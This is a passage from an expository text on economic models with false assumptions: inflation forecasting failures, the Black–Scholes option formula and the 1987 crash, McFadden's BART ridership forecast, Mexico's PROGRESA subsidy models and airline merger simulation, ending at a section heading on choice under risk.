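From 2009 to 2012 the repair cut the average error from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4. From 2021 to 2023 the repaired equation missed by 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the old one. The critics' claim holds here, since the repair that restored accuracy made the next failure worse. The repair was reasonable, because expectations had become steadier and many economists thought the curve had flattened, but it was a mistake to treat both as permanent.

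### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Central banks made similar but larger errors. In December 2021 the median Federal Reserve policymaker projected that inflation, on the bank's preferred measure, would be 2.6 per cent in 2022. It was about 5.8 per cent. The same month, the European Central Bank's staff projected 3.2 per cent for the euro area in 2022, and inflation was 8.4 per cent. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5 per cent the following April. It reached 9 per cent that month and peaked at 11.1 per cent in October.

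No model could have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which sharply raised gas prices in 2022. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages of goods caused most of the early rise in American inflation, and that a tight labour market contributed little at first but had more persistent effects. Surprise events were only part of the explanation, however. Alberto Cavallo, Francesco Lippi and Ken Miyahara found that firms also changed prices more often after the large rise in costs, so the costs reached customers faster. A model in which a fixed fraction of firms reset their prices each quarter leaves out this change. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had published evidence of this weakness more than a decade earlier.

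The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. He was more critical of the Bank's methods. Its main model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, had significant shortcomings, and its software was out of date. Staff made up for this with many adjustments based on judgement, which left them with an unwieldy system. Bernanke recommended replacing or thoroughly rebuilding COMPASS, and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast.

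### Repairs after a break

Judgement-based adjustments are not always sloppy. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied since the 1990s why forecasts fail after a regime shift. They trace most systematic failures to changes in a series' long-run average, and find that other parameter changes affect forecasts much less.

Suppose that inflation averages 2 per cent, that half of any deviation from this average disappears each year, and that a forecaster has estimated both correctly. The average then shifts to 6 per cent, and inflation settles there. The forecaster's model gives 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4 per cent for next year, which is 2 points too low. If inflation stays at 6, the forecast will be 2 points too low every year until someone changes the model. If instead the average stays at 2 and only the speed at which inflation returns to it changes, the forecasts are too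 high in some years and too low in others, and the errors roughly cancel.

An *intercept correction* adds the latest error to the next forecast. In the example this gives 4 + 2 = 6, which is right. But the latest error also includes chance variation, which the correction adds to the forecast. If nothing has shifted, the correction increases the typical error by about 41 per cent, because it combines the noise of two years. It improves accuracy only when the bias is larger than the typical size of the noise. It also does not help the forecaster predict the effect of a rise in interest rates, because it changes the level of the forecast but not the model's other parameters.

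In 2014, Hendry and Grayham Mizon drew the harsher conclusion that the mathematics of DSGE models fails when a central bank most needs them. The people in these models usually forecast by averaging over a known set of possibilities. After an unforeseen shift, the average they calculated beforehand is wrong, so the mathematics used to derive their behaviour no longer holds.

Central banks have since relied less on a single forecast. The Bank of England published scenarios in May 2025, including one in which wage and price rises proved more persistent, and in November it began to publish each policymaker's own reasoning. The European Central Bank's strategy of June 2025 commits it to consider risks through scenarios as well as the most likely path. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped its 2020 plan, suited to the conditions of the 2010s, to let inflation run above 2 per cent for a time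 after it had been too low.

Roman Frydman and Morten Tabor want to build unforeseeable change into the models themselves. In *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, Tabor suggests that the missing disinflation may simply mean that the Phillips curve had changed. In Frydman and Tabor's models, parameters move within stated bounds, but nobody knows in advance when or how far. Rational people with the same information can therefore make different forecasts. Economists can estimate the parameters' past values and test whether they stayed within the bounds.

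This better reflects what the forecaster doesn't know, but the forecaster must still choose the bounds, and the obvious way is to base them on the past. Suppose that, in the two equations for core inflation, the effect of unemployment can lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5, and expected inflation anywhere from 2 per cent to the previous year's rate. The forecast for 2022 then ranges from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, but actual core inflation was above that range, at 6.2 per cent.

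## The Black–Scholes option formula before and after the 1987 crash

Option traders, like the forecasters at central banks, rely on a model whose assumptions they know to be false, and they correct it by hand. An *option* is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a *call*) or sell (a *put*) something at a fixed price, the *strike price*, on or before a fixed date. The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the fair price of an option in 1973, and Robert Merton derived it more generally the same year. Market prices agreed closely with the formula for about a decade, but they have not done so since October 1987.

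### A price without a forecast

Suppose that a share costs $100 today and will cost either $110 or $90 in three months. A call with a strike price of $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. A trader who sells one call and buys half a share will end up with $45 whether the share rises ($55 − $10) or falls ($45 − $0). Ignoring interest, a certain $45 should cost $45 today. Half a share costs $50, so the call must be worth $5. If somebody paid $6 for the call, the seller could buy half a share and make a certain profit of $1.

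Nobody needs to know how likely the share is to rise. The half share is a *hedge*, a position that cancels the risk of another. Black, Scholes and Merton applied the idea to a share whose price can change at any moment, so that the trader must keep adjusting the hedge. The price of the call is then

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rτ) × N(d₂),

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√τ.

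S is the share price, K the strike price, τ the number of years until the option expires and r the interest rate on a safe loan. The *volatility*, σ, is the typical size of the share's percentage changes over a year. N(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x.

For a three-month call with a strike price of $100 on a share trading at $100, an interest rate of 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent give d₁ = 0.15 and d₂ = 0.05, so N(d₁) is 0.560 and N(d₂) is 0.520. The call is worth 55.96 − 51.48, or $4.49 when calculated from unrounded figures. N(d₁) is also the hedge ratio, so the seller would start by holding 0.56 of a share.

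The formula holds only if volatility is constant, the share price never jumps, and traders can adjust their hedges continuously and at no cost. Traders must also be able to borrow at the risk-free rate and sell borrowed shares freely. The sociologist MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls these assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Commissions were high, American rules forbade investors to buy shares entirely on credit, and share lenders kept most or all of the interest on the proceeds when borrowers sold the shares. Even small commissions matter, because a trader who adjusts a hedge a hundred times as often pays about ten times as much in commissions.

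A jump in the share price causes a larger loss. If the share in the first example falls to $70 instead of $90, the trader's half share is worth $35, $10 less than expected. If the share jumps to $130, the half share is worth $65 but the trader owes $30 on the call, which also leaves $35. In both cases the trader loses $10 on an option that sold for $5.

Black knew that the model's assumptions were false, and later wrote an article called "The Holes in Black–Scholes". But finance theorists could cite Friedman's 1953 essay to defend their use of false assumptions. "Of course you don't worry about the assumptions," the Chicago economist Merton Miller told MacKenzie, who quotes him in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). The book's title comes from Friedman's remark that economic theory is an engine for analysing the world, not a photograph of it.

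### The same volatility at every strike price

Traders can look up four of the formula's five inputs, but not the fifth, the share's future volatility. They therefore often run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce an option's market price, which they call its *implied volatility*. If the call in the example sells for $5.47 instead of $4.49, its implied volatility is 25 per cent.

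The formula can be tested by comparing options on the same share that expire on the same day. Volatility is a property of the share, so these options should all have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

The formula predicted option prices poorly at first. Black and Scholes compared it with a New York broker's records of option sales and found only an approximate fit. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern exchange for options, opened on 26 April 1973, and call prices that day were 30 to 40 per cent above the formula's. At 35 per cent above the formula's price, the call in the example would cost $6.06 and have an implied volatility of 28 per cent. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices, telephoned Scholes and said, "Your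 model is a joke." Scholes's student Dan Galai found that Chicago prices differed from the formula's even more than New York prices had.

According to MacKenzie, the discrepancies between the formula's prices and market prices in Chicago were too small to matter economically by the late 1970s. Mark Rubinstein, a finance professor at Berkeley, tested the formula on the 30 most active groups of options in Chicago from August 1976 to August 1978, and it broadly passed. Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, began trading later, and from April 1986 until the crash of October 1987 their implied volatilities were about the same at every strike price.

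### Whether traders made the formula true

In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that the formula did not describe a pattern that already existed. Prices moved towards it because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. Sociologists call this *performativity*, a term they took from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances such as "I bet you sixpence" that do something instead of describing something. A realist would suppose instead that the formula succeeded because it was roughly true, and that traders needed a few years to discover this.

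Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices. The instructions explained how to find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buy the one with the lower volatility and sell the other. If one option has an implied volatility of 18 per cent and the other 24, buying raises the first option's price and selling lowers the second's. If enough traders do this, they will equalise the implied volatilities whether or not the share's real volatility is constant. Rubinstein therefore tested the formula in a market where traders were already removing the differences he was looking for.

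The formula also helped change the market. Regulators had suspected that options were a form of gambling, and the exchange's lawyer believed that the theory ended this suspicion. American regulators then allowed options dealers to buy shares entirely on credit if their holdings were close to the formula's hedge. As investment banks came to hold very large numbers of options, they could use the theory to find which risks cancelled one another and hedge only the remainder, which made their trading costs very small.

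Traders could not have made just any formula true. Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that MacKenzie himself calls the opposite claim crude. Suppose everybody had adopted a formula that priced the call in the example at $2. Anyone who bought it, sold 0.56 of a borrowed share and kept adjusting the hedge would have made about $2.49, whether the share rose or fell, as long as its volatility stayed near 20 per cent. Because the cost of hedging limits the price, part of the Black–Scholes formula's success did not depend on its popularity.

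It is also unclear how much of the early fall in option prices came from the formula, because the formula and the Chicago exchange both appeared in 1973. Before then, brokers sold options privately, often to members of the public who could not easily compare prices. On the exchange, professionals competed to buy and sell standard contracts, and Smith, Gode and Sunder have shown in laboratory markets how much trading rules alone can affect market outcomes. In *Option markets and implied volatility*, Mixon (2009) compared modern prices with those of the nineteenth century. He found that option prices fell sharply, relative to the actual volatility of shares, as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, which suggests that the new market caused much of the decline.

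But Mixon also found that nineteenth-century implied volatilities differed between strike prices much as they do now. This supports MacKenzie and Millo on the more important point, because if unequal implied volatilities are normal, the equal ones of the late 1970s and the 1980s were the exception, and they existed when traders were following instructions to make them equal.

Brisset (2017) objects in *On Performativity* that the formula never made itself true, and that the 1987 crash is empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. He is right about share prices. Traders can bring two option prices into line by buying one option and selling the other, but this does not stop the share price from jumping. Benoit Mandelbrot had shown in 1963 that large price changes are much more common than the bell curve predicts, and they remained so while option prices agreed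 with the formula.

The objection has less force against MacKenzie's own claim that the theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true". Brisset and MacKenzie both accept that option prices came to match the formula. Brisset also requires the assumptions to have become true, whereas for MacKenzie it is enough that the prices matched and some assumptions came closer to the truth.

The traders Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb went further in 2011, arguing that option traders never used the formula and relied on rules of thumb. MacKenzie found that some traders read their quotations straight from Black's price sheets, which makes "never" hard to accept, but this does not show what most traders did.

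The formula was accurate up to 1987 partly because traders kept option prices in line with it for as long as they trusted it. Its success was therefore not an accident, but it depended on trust that could disappear in a day. An instrumentalist who looked only at the predictions would have seen nothing wrong, since the formula had priced options accurately through years of changing share prices and interest rates.

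### Selling into a falling market

In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could trade as the formula's hedge prescribes and get nearly the same protection against a market fall as they would from buying puts. In the 1980s his firm and others sold this service to pension funds and other large investors as *portfolio insurance*.

Suppose an investor has 100 shares at $100 each and wants three months' protection against the price falling below $100. With the volatility and interest rate used earlier, the formula implies that the investor should hold about 56 shares and keep the rest in cash. If the price soon falls, the investor should hold 36 shares at $95, 18 at $90 and two at $80. The formula assumes that these sales do not affect the price. This is reasonable for one investor, but if many follow the same plan, each fall leads to sales that cause a further fall.

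On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day percentage fall, and the S&P 500 fell about 20 per cent. Portfolio insurers mostly traded S&P 500 *futures*, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and the futures price fell 29 per cent. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that, on the formula's assumptions, the chance of a fall that large in the futures price was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. At a volatility of 20 per cent, a typical daily change is 1.3 per cent.

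In New Left Review, Donald MacKenzie and Alice Bamford use the term *counterperformativity* for cases in which using a model undermines its assumptions. Their main example is the 1987 crash. That day, a futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that he would drive prices to zero if he tried to make all the sales that portfolio insurance required. MacKenzie and Bamford add that nobody can be sure how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

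*From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023) is less cautious and holds that indiscriminate use of the formula considerably amplified the crash. This is possible, since Sircar and Papanicolaou calculated in 1998 that hedging by the formula makes the share price itself more volatile, a result cited in *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014). However, the finance professor Richard Roll pointed out soon after the crash that share prices had fallen that month in all 23 countries he compared, and in many of them few investors used such strategies. Portfolio insurance probably made the American fall faster and deeper, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

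### The skew

After the crash, the implied volatilities of S&P 500 options were no longer equal, but higher at low strike prices than at high ones, a pattern traders call the *skew*. If implied volatility rises on both sides of the current price, they call the pattern a *smile*. The table shows the effect of an invented skew on three options on the $100 share, all with three months to run.

| Option | Price at 20 per cent volatility | Implied volatility with the skew | Price with the skew |
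|---|---|---|---|
| Put, strike price 85 | $0.16 | 30 per cent | $0.85 |
| Call, strike price 100 | $4.49 | 20 per cent | $4.49 |
| Call, strike price 115 | $0.49 | 15 per cent | $0.14 |

The put with a strike price of $85 costs five times as much as the formula implies, and its seller has good reason to charge that much. Suppose a trader sells the put for 16 cents and hedges by selling 0.04 of a borrowed share. If the share then falls overnight to $80, a drop like the whole market's in 1987, the put is worth $5.76. After the 76 cents gained on the hedge and the 16 cents received for the put, the trader has lost $4.84, about thirty times the put's price. Before October 1987, a trader could regard such a loss as a theoretical worry.

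The skew has lasted ever since. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, wrote that the formula had become "increasingly unreliable" in the markets where one would expect it to be most accurate. These markets had heavy trading and low costs, so the formula was failing even as its assumptions about trading conditions became more realistic. Its assumptions about the share price were no more accurate than before, and traders had stopped acting as if they were true.

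### Functions that matched every price

The obvious repair was to let volatility vary. In 1994 Rubinstein, Bruno Dupire, and Emanuel Derman with Iraj Kani separately proposed models in which volatility is a function of the share price and the date, σ(S, t). Volatility might be 15 per cent if the index stands at 450 in June and 25 per cent if it stands at 380. Traders can still hedge an option perfectly in these models, because the share price remains the only source of risk. The modeller chooses the function to fit today's option prices, and it can be flexible enough to match every one exactly.

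The exact match is not evidence that the function is right, as with overfitting in general. A correct function would still be correct a week later, because the model allows volatility to change only with the index and the date. Dumas, Fleming and Whaley (1998) used this to test the models in *Implied volatility functions*, with data on S&P 500 options from June 1988 to December 1993. They fitted a function to one week's option prices and used it to price the same options a week later.

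Dumas, Fleming and Whaley compared the new models with a crude procedure that has no theory behind it. The procedure takes the implied volatilities from the Black–Scholes formula, fits a smooth curve through them across strike prices and expiry dates, and uses the same curve a week later. This contradicts the formula, which requires a single volatility. The new models predicted and hedged no better than the crude procedure. Their 1996 draft had reported that the new models did worse.

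The volatility functions failed because they changed from week to week. News can make the whole market more volatile even if the index is at the same level as the week before, and a model in which volatility depends only on the index and the date cannot account for this. The added realism did not help because the model replaced the false assumption that volatility is constant with a subtler one, that a temporary relationship between volatility, the index and the date would last.

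In *Recovering Stochastic Processes from Option Prices*, Jackwerth and Rubinstein compared a wider range of methods, including models with randomly varying volatility, models with jumps in the share price, and the simple rules traders used to predict the smile. The traders' rules seemed to do best, although some of the academic models were not far behind.

Rosenberg (1999), in *Implied volatility functions*, found that curves fitted to implied volatility matched the data closely on a given day but were unstable over time. He used 53,714 observations of options on S&P 500 futures from 1983 to 1998. A curve refitted every Wednesday explained about 98 per cent of the differences in implied volatility between strike prices that day. A single curve for the whole period explained only 11 per cent if it depended on the strike price, and 40 per cent if it depended on how far the strike price was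 from the current price.

He then looked for the part of the pattern that lasts. The overall level of implied volatility changes with the news, so he modelled it separately. He divided each option's implied volatility by that of an option whose strike price equalled the current market price, and measured the distance between the two strike prices in standard deviations. A single curve, fixed for sixteen years, explained 91 per cent of the variation in these ratios. The sixteen years include the crash, but nearly all the observations probably come from after it, when trading was heavier, so the result is weak evidence that the curve would survive another shock of that size.

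### What a broken formula measures

Traders still use the Black–Scholes formula to quote option prices to one another. In *The Peculiar Logic of the Black-Scholes Model*, the philosopher Weatherall (2017) finds this peculiar because traders calculate implied volatility by assuming that the share has one constant volatility, but get a different volatility for each strike price.

Weatherall grants that there is no logical contradiction here, since the share might have a constant volatility about which traders disagree, or some of them might pay extra for protection. But this can't explain why the formula is so widely used, because most traders don't believe that the volatility is constant. He gives two better reasons. The first is that traders at different firms need a common language. Implied volatility lets them compare options with different strike prices and expiry dates, and agree on a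 trade without revealing the models their own firms use to value the options.

If the Black–Scholes formula's assumptions were true, implied volatility would be the same at every strike price, so the actual pattern of implied volatilities shows how far the assumptions fail and in what direction. In an invented example, the formula at a volatility of 20 per cent gives about a 5 per cent chance that a share will be below $85 in three months. A buyer who pays 85 cents for a put with an $85 strike price, instead of the formula's 16 cents, evidently thinks a large fall is more likely than that, or especially dislikes the prospect. From option prices at many strikes, a trader can work out a curve of implied probabilities to replace the formula's bell curve.

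Cifuentes and Charlin (2024), in *Further Reflections Based on the Black–Scholes (B-S) Model*, add that the formula is useful for hedging even though it gets prices wrong. They think this is because the slope of a function is easier to approximate than the function itself. In general the slope is harder to approximate, since a ripple too small to notice in a price can have a very steep slope. A likelier reason is that traders set the volatility to make the formula match the option's market price before they calculate the hedge. The hedge is still slightly wrong when there is a skew, because implied volatility tends to change with the share price. Rosenberg's version of the hedge has an extra term for this.

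Weatherall's argument is not a defence of Friedman's rule that a theory should be judged by its predictions. The formula's central prediction, that implied volatility is the same at every strike price, has failed every year since 1987. The formula is still useful to traders because it converts any reasonable option price into exactly one volatility, much as a currency table converts dollars into euros, and no price can prove a conversion wrong. For the same reason, a trader cannot use the formula to find out why the put costs 85 cents. Fear of a crash and a shortage of people willing to sell insurance against one would produce the same skew, and the trader needs evidence from outside the formula to separate them, such as how often large falls happen.

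## Forecasts checked after a new railway, a school subsidy and airline mergers

Option traders can check a formula against new prices every day, but economists who forecast the effect of a new policy usually have only one outcome to check against, and they seldom do so. A few have fitted a simplified model before a change and compared its predictions with what happened afterwards.

### A railway that nobody had ridden

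In the early 1970s San Francisco was about to get a new electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Transport planners relied on *gravity models*, which divide a city into zones and predict that traffic between two zones rises with the number of people and jobs in them and falls with the travel time. Such a model can predict little about a kind of transport that doesn't exist yet. The Berkeley economist McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that he wanted an "acid test" for a different kind of model, one of individual travellers. His team surveyed people before BART was running, forecast how they would get to work, and interviewed the same people in 1975.

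McFadden assumed that each traveller picks the option with the highest *utility*, or personal value. One part of the utility, V, depends on things the economist can measure, such as cost and travel time. The rest is personal taste, which the economist cannot see. If tastes for the different options are unrelated and follow a particular bell-like curve, the probability that a traveller chooses option i is

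P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(Vₙ)).

In this model, called the *logit* model, the odds between any two options do not depend on what else is available. Suppose that V is zero for both the car and a red bus, so that half the travellers take each. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The three options now have equal V, so the formula gives each a third of the travellers, and the car's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent. In reality half would still drive and a quarter would take each colour of bus. The error comes from assuming that tastes for different options are unrelated, when anyone who dislikes red buses will dislike blue ones too.

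A background paper for the 2000 Nobel Prize, which McFadden shared, credits the economist Gerard Debreu with noticing the problem in 1960, in an earlier model by a psychologist. One repair is the *nested* logit, in which the traveller in effect first chooses between car and bus, then between bus colours. In 1984 McFadden and the econometrician Jerry Hausman devised a test of the assumption. If it holds, leaving some options out of the data should not systematically change the estimates for the rest.

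The error shrinks when the economist knows more about the travellers. Suppose that half of them own cars and choose the car over the red bus nine times in ten, while the other half choose the bus nine times in ten. The overall split is again 50 to 50. When the blue buses arrive, the formula gives the car 82 per cent of trips among the owners and 5 per cent among the rest, or 44 per cent overall. That is still wrong, but much closer than 33 per cent. McFadden's method used information about individuals, which the gravity models lost by averaging.

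In his Nobel lecture, published in Spanish as *Decisiones económicas*, McFadden (2001) compared the forecast with what 631 travellers did. The standard error is the typical size of the error caused by imprecise parameter estimates.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share (%) | Standard error | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 11.4 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 22.9 | 10.7 | 21.7 |
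| Bus | 14.9 | 3.7 | 12.2 |
| BART | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

The official forecast, loosely based on a gravity model, was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of trips to work. According to the transport research magazine ACCESS, the railway itself forecast a total of 258,500 riders in 1975, but the actual figure was 131,400.

McFadden said in the lecture that his team had been lucky to come so close, given the standard errors. With a standard error of 2.5 points, even a sound model had only about a 3 per cent chance of landing within a tenth of a point. But luck explains only how close the forecast came. The official forecast of 15 per cent was about three and a half standard errors from McFadden's, so he had good reason to reject it before the ridership was known. The model also distinguished likely riders from other people. It gave the 39 people who ended up using BART an average probability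 of 29 per cent of doing so, and everybody else about 5 per cent.

McFadden also wrote that, to some extent, "we were right for the wrong reasons". His team overestimated how far people would walk to a station, so it underestimated how many would need a car or bus to get there. An official who used the model to plan station car parks would have planned badly, even though its overall forecast was good.

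The red bus problem may also have affected the forecast. If BART drew riders mainly from buses, a formula that assumes it draws from every option in proportion to its share would predict too many bus riders and too few car travellers. The forecast missed in those directions, but by less than one standard error each time, so this is only a suspicion. In any case, the false assumption could do little damage to the forecast of BART's share, which depended mostly on how travellers valued time and money. It would matter more to a bus company forecasting how many passengers it would lose.

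McFadden offered a reason why models of self-interested travellers should stay roughly right. People misjudge distances and costs, but they learn rules, such as adding up the distances on a map before a trip, that protect them from gross mistakes. If so, the models should do worst with unfamiliar options, such as a new railway, for which people have no rules yet. His argument therefore supports forecasts for established services more than it supports the BART forecast.

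### Paying families to keep children at school

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural mothers if their children went to school. In autumn 1998 a mother received 70 pesos a month for a child in the third grade, rising to 225 for a boy and 255 for a girl in the ninth. To evaluate the programme, the government picked 320 villages at random to start early and made 186 others wait.

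Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect of a Mexican school subsidy using only families that had not received it. They published the study in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. No past data contained a subsidy, and school was free, so nobody had ever faced a different price for it. Lucas had said that economists need a structural model in situations like this.

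They solved this by using children's wages. In the simplest version, a family sends a child to school if it values schooling more than the wage, w, that the child could earn. With a subsidy of b, the family compares the value of schooling with w − b, so a subsidy of 100 pesos should have the same effect as a wage 100 pesos lower. Suppose that 60 per cent of children attend school in villages where they could earn 600 pesos a month, and 70 per cent in villages where they could earn 500. If the families are otherwise alike, a subsidy of 100 pesos a month should raise attendance in the higher-wage villages from 60 to 70 per cent. Wages varied partly because some villages were closer to a city than others.

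The full model is far more elaborate, and plainly false in places. Parents plan births and every child's schooling over the years until the mother is 59, and they can neither save nor borrow. To keep the calculation manageable, Todd and Wolpin also assumed that no child works while an older sibling doesn't, and that a child attends school only if all younger siblings of the same sex do. About 1 per cent of households broke the first rule in 1997 and about 5 per cent broke the second. These are negligibility assumptions in Musgrave's sense, and the data support them. The assumption that families can't save looks worse, but Todd and Wolpin estimated that an extra peso was worth nearly as much to a family in a good year as in a bad one, so families would gain little by moving money between years. This is weaker support than the count of households, because the estimate comes from a model without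 saving.

The table gives the percentage of children aged 12 to 15 at school in 1998, in the landless households that Todd and Wolpin studied.

| | Girls, actual | Girls, model | Boys, actual | Boys, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages with the subsidy | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Villages without it | 66.5 | 61.8 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Difference | 7.9 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

The first row is impressive, and Todd and Wolpin emphasised it, but the model did worse on the difference between the rows, which is what a government wants to know. It put attendance without the subsidy too low and the effect of the subsidy too high, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Todd and Wolpin measured the effect from actual attendance, which removes the first error. They predicted a rise of 6 to 10 points for girls, against 8 to 12 in the experiment, depending on the comparison. For boys they predicted 8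 to 11 points, against 3 to 7 in the experiment.

The model also failed for children who had finished primary school but fallen behind their age group, who are the children a school subsidy most needs to reach. It overpredicted their attendance under the subsidy by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys.

However, the experiment had only about 200 children in each group, so chance alone moves the measured difference by 4 or 5 points. Todd and Wolpin report that when they included families with land, the subsidy affected boys about as much as girls. The evidence supports the model's prediction of a substantial effect, but it is too weak to judge the model more precisely.

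### What a wage does not reveal

The crucial assumption is that a peso of subsidy counts for as much as a peso of lost wages. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2010) tested it by fitting its own model to both groups of villages, with separate parameters for the grant and the wage. A peso of grant moved families towards school about four times as strongly as a peso cut in wages. This ratio is imprecise, with a standard error of more than 1, but a statistical test clearly rejected equal effects.

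Attanasio and colleagues suggest two explanations. Families may value the same money differently when a child is working. Or it may matter who receives the money, since PROGRESA paid the mother, whereas a child's wage could go to the child or to either parent. Wage data could not have revealed this, because nobody had yet paid mothers to send children to school.

To see how much the assumption mattered, they also fitted their model only to the villages without the subsidy, treating a peso of grant as equal to a peso of wages. This version predicted that attendance among boys aged 10 to 16 would rise by 3.1 percentage points, but in the experiment it rose by 5. The model with separate parameters for grants and wages gave 4.7, but this was not a forecast, because that model had been fitted to the villages that received the grant.

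The two models shared a false assumption, but Todd and Wolpin's forecast was too high for boys and this one's was too low. Differences between the samples may account for part of the contrast. Still, even knowing how far an assumption is from the truth doesn't settle which way the forecast will err, because the other parameters adjust to fit the data and the direction of the error depends on how they do so.

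The programme also raised children's wages, an input to both models. Attanasio and colleagues estimate that these wages rose by 6 per cent, because employers had fewer children to hire as more of them left work for school. Todd and Wolpin had treated wages as fixed. They calculated that a 25 per cent rise would reduce the subsidy's long-run effect on schooling to 85 per cent of its size for girls and 69 per cent for boys. A 6 per cent rise would reduce it much less. Treating wages as fixed could cause serious forecasting errors for a bigger programme, or where employers depend more on children.

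Despite all these disagreements, both teams concluded that the government should move money from the primary grades to the secondary ones. In Todd and Wolpin's simulation, this raised the long-run gain in girls' schooling from 0.54 to 0.68 years at about the same cost per family. The reason is clear without a model, because more than 96 per cent of children aged 6 to 11 were at school even in the villages without the subsidy, so paying their parents could hardly raise attendance. According to Attanasio and colleagues, the Mexican government later piloted versions of the programme along these lines.

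### Mergers and the price of a ticket

When two competing firms want to merge, competition authorities usually have to decide beforehand whether prices will rise. Since the 1990s economists have often advised them using *merger simulation*, which Leonard and Zona (2008) describe as the main use of structural models to predict the effects of a change in competition.

Suppose that two airlines fly the same route. Each sells 100 − 2p + r seats, where p is its own fare and r is its rival's, and each seat costs it c dollars. The economist observes that both charge $60. If each airline maximises its own profit and takes the other's fare as given, the fare works out as

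p = (100 + 2c) / 3,

so c must be $40. Once the airlines merge, one owner sets both fares, and passengers who leave one airline for the other are no longer lost. The best fare is then

p = (100 + c) / 2,

or $70. The simulation predicts a rise of $10.

Without seeing the airlines' accounts, the economist inferred the $40 cost from the observed fare and an assumption about how the airlines compete, so a mistake in that assumption makes the cost wrong too. If the airlines were already avoiding competition and $60 was the fare that maximized their joint profit, the cost must have been $20, and the merger will not change the fare. The forecast also assumes that costs stay the same after the merger, which may be wrong even if the $40 estimate is right. If combining the fleets cuts the cost to $30, the fare will rise to $65 instead of $70.

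American airlines merged in a wave in the 1980s after the government stopped controlling fares. In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Peters (2006) simulated five of these mergers and compared the predicted fares with the actual fares. The standard method was not generally accurate. Peters then used information from after the mergers to work out what else had moved the fares. In an earlier draft, which covered six mergers, the change of ownership accounted for a large part of the rise, and changes in costs or in how the firms competed accounted for most of the rest. The published article emphasises competition. Peters concluded that departures from the assumed behaviour were an important reason for the errors, and that simulations would predict better if they allowed for more kinds of behaviour.

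After a merger, changes in costs and competition are hard to separate, for the same reason that the economist in the example could not tell $40 from $20. Gayle and Le (2015), in *Measuring Merger Cost Effects*, found that two later mergers, of Delta with Northwest and of United with Continental, were associated with lower costs per passenger. But they had no cost data either, and inferred the savings from a model of how airlines behave.

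The clearest evidence against the usual assumption about competition comes from the American beer market. In 2008 the brewers Miller and Coors combined their US businesses. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2017 that the combined firm and its larger rival, Anheuser-Busch, raised their prices sharply after the merger. The standard model could not explain why Anheuser-Busch raised its prices so much. Miller and Weinberg estimated that beer cost 6 to 8 per cent more than it would have if the brewers had still been competing in the way the model assumes.

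Merger simulations can also predict well. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven studied a merger between two sellers of painkillers in Sweden, after which the merged firm raised its prices by about 40 per cent. Their simulation had implied a large increase, which would have been enough for a competition authority to recognise that the merger was a concern.

The logit model's false assumption matters more here than it did for BART, because a merger raises prices only to the extent that customers who leave one firm would go to the other. With two cheap airlines and an expensive one, the model predicts that passengers who leave one cheap airline will split between the other two in proportion to their size, regardless of which is more similar, so it understates how much a merger of the two cheap airlines would raise fares. Merger economists therefore usually use the nested version or a more flexible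 one.

A merger can also lead other firms to change what they offer. Defenders of airline mergers have argued that if fares rise on a route, a rival that carries passengers through a connecting airport will start flying direct. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) tests this by fitting a model to data from 2006 and applying it to three later mergers. Suppose that three in ten airlines of a certain type fly a route direct. A rival of that type that offers only connections probably has a lower than three in ten chance of switching, because it has already chosen not to fly direct, which suggests that its costs of doing so are higher than average. Taking account of these past choices changed the predictions materially.

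Few economists have made such checks. Linder (2023), in *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry*, still described the accuracy of the standard method as a largely unanswered question, seventeen years after Peters's article.

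## Choices under risk predicted by economic formulas and by machine learning

Economists who study gambles can check their forecasts against thousands of outcomes, unlike those who simulate mergers. In a typical experiment, people choose between two lotteries or state a lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum they would find just as attractive. For decades, economists predicted these answers with short formulas. They can now compare the formulas with machine-learning programs that assume almost nothing about how people choose.

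### From average payouts to prospect theory

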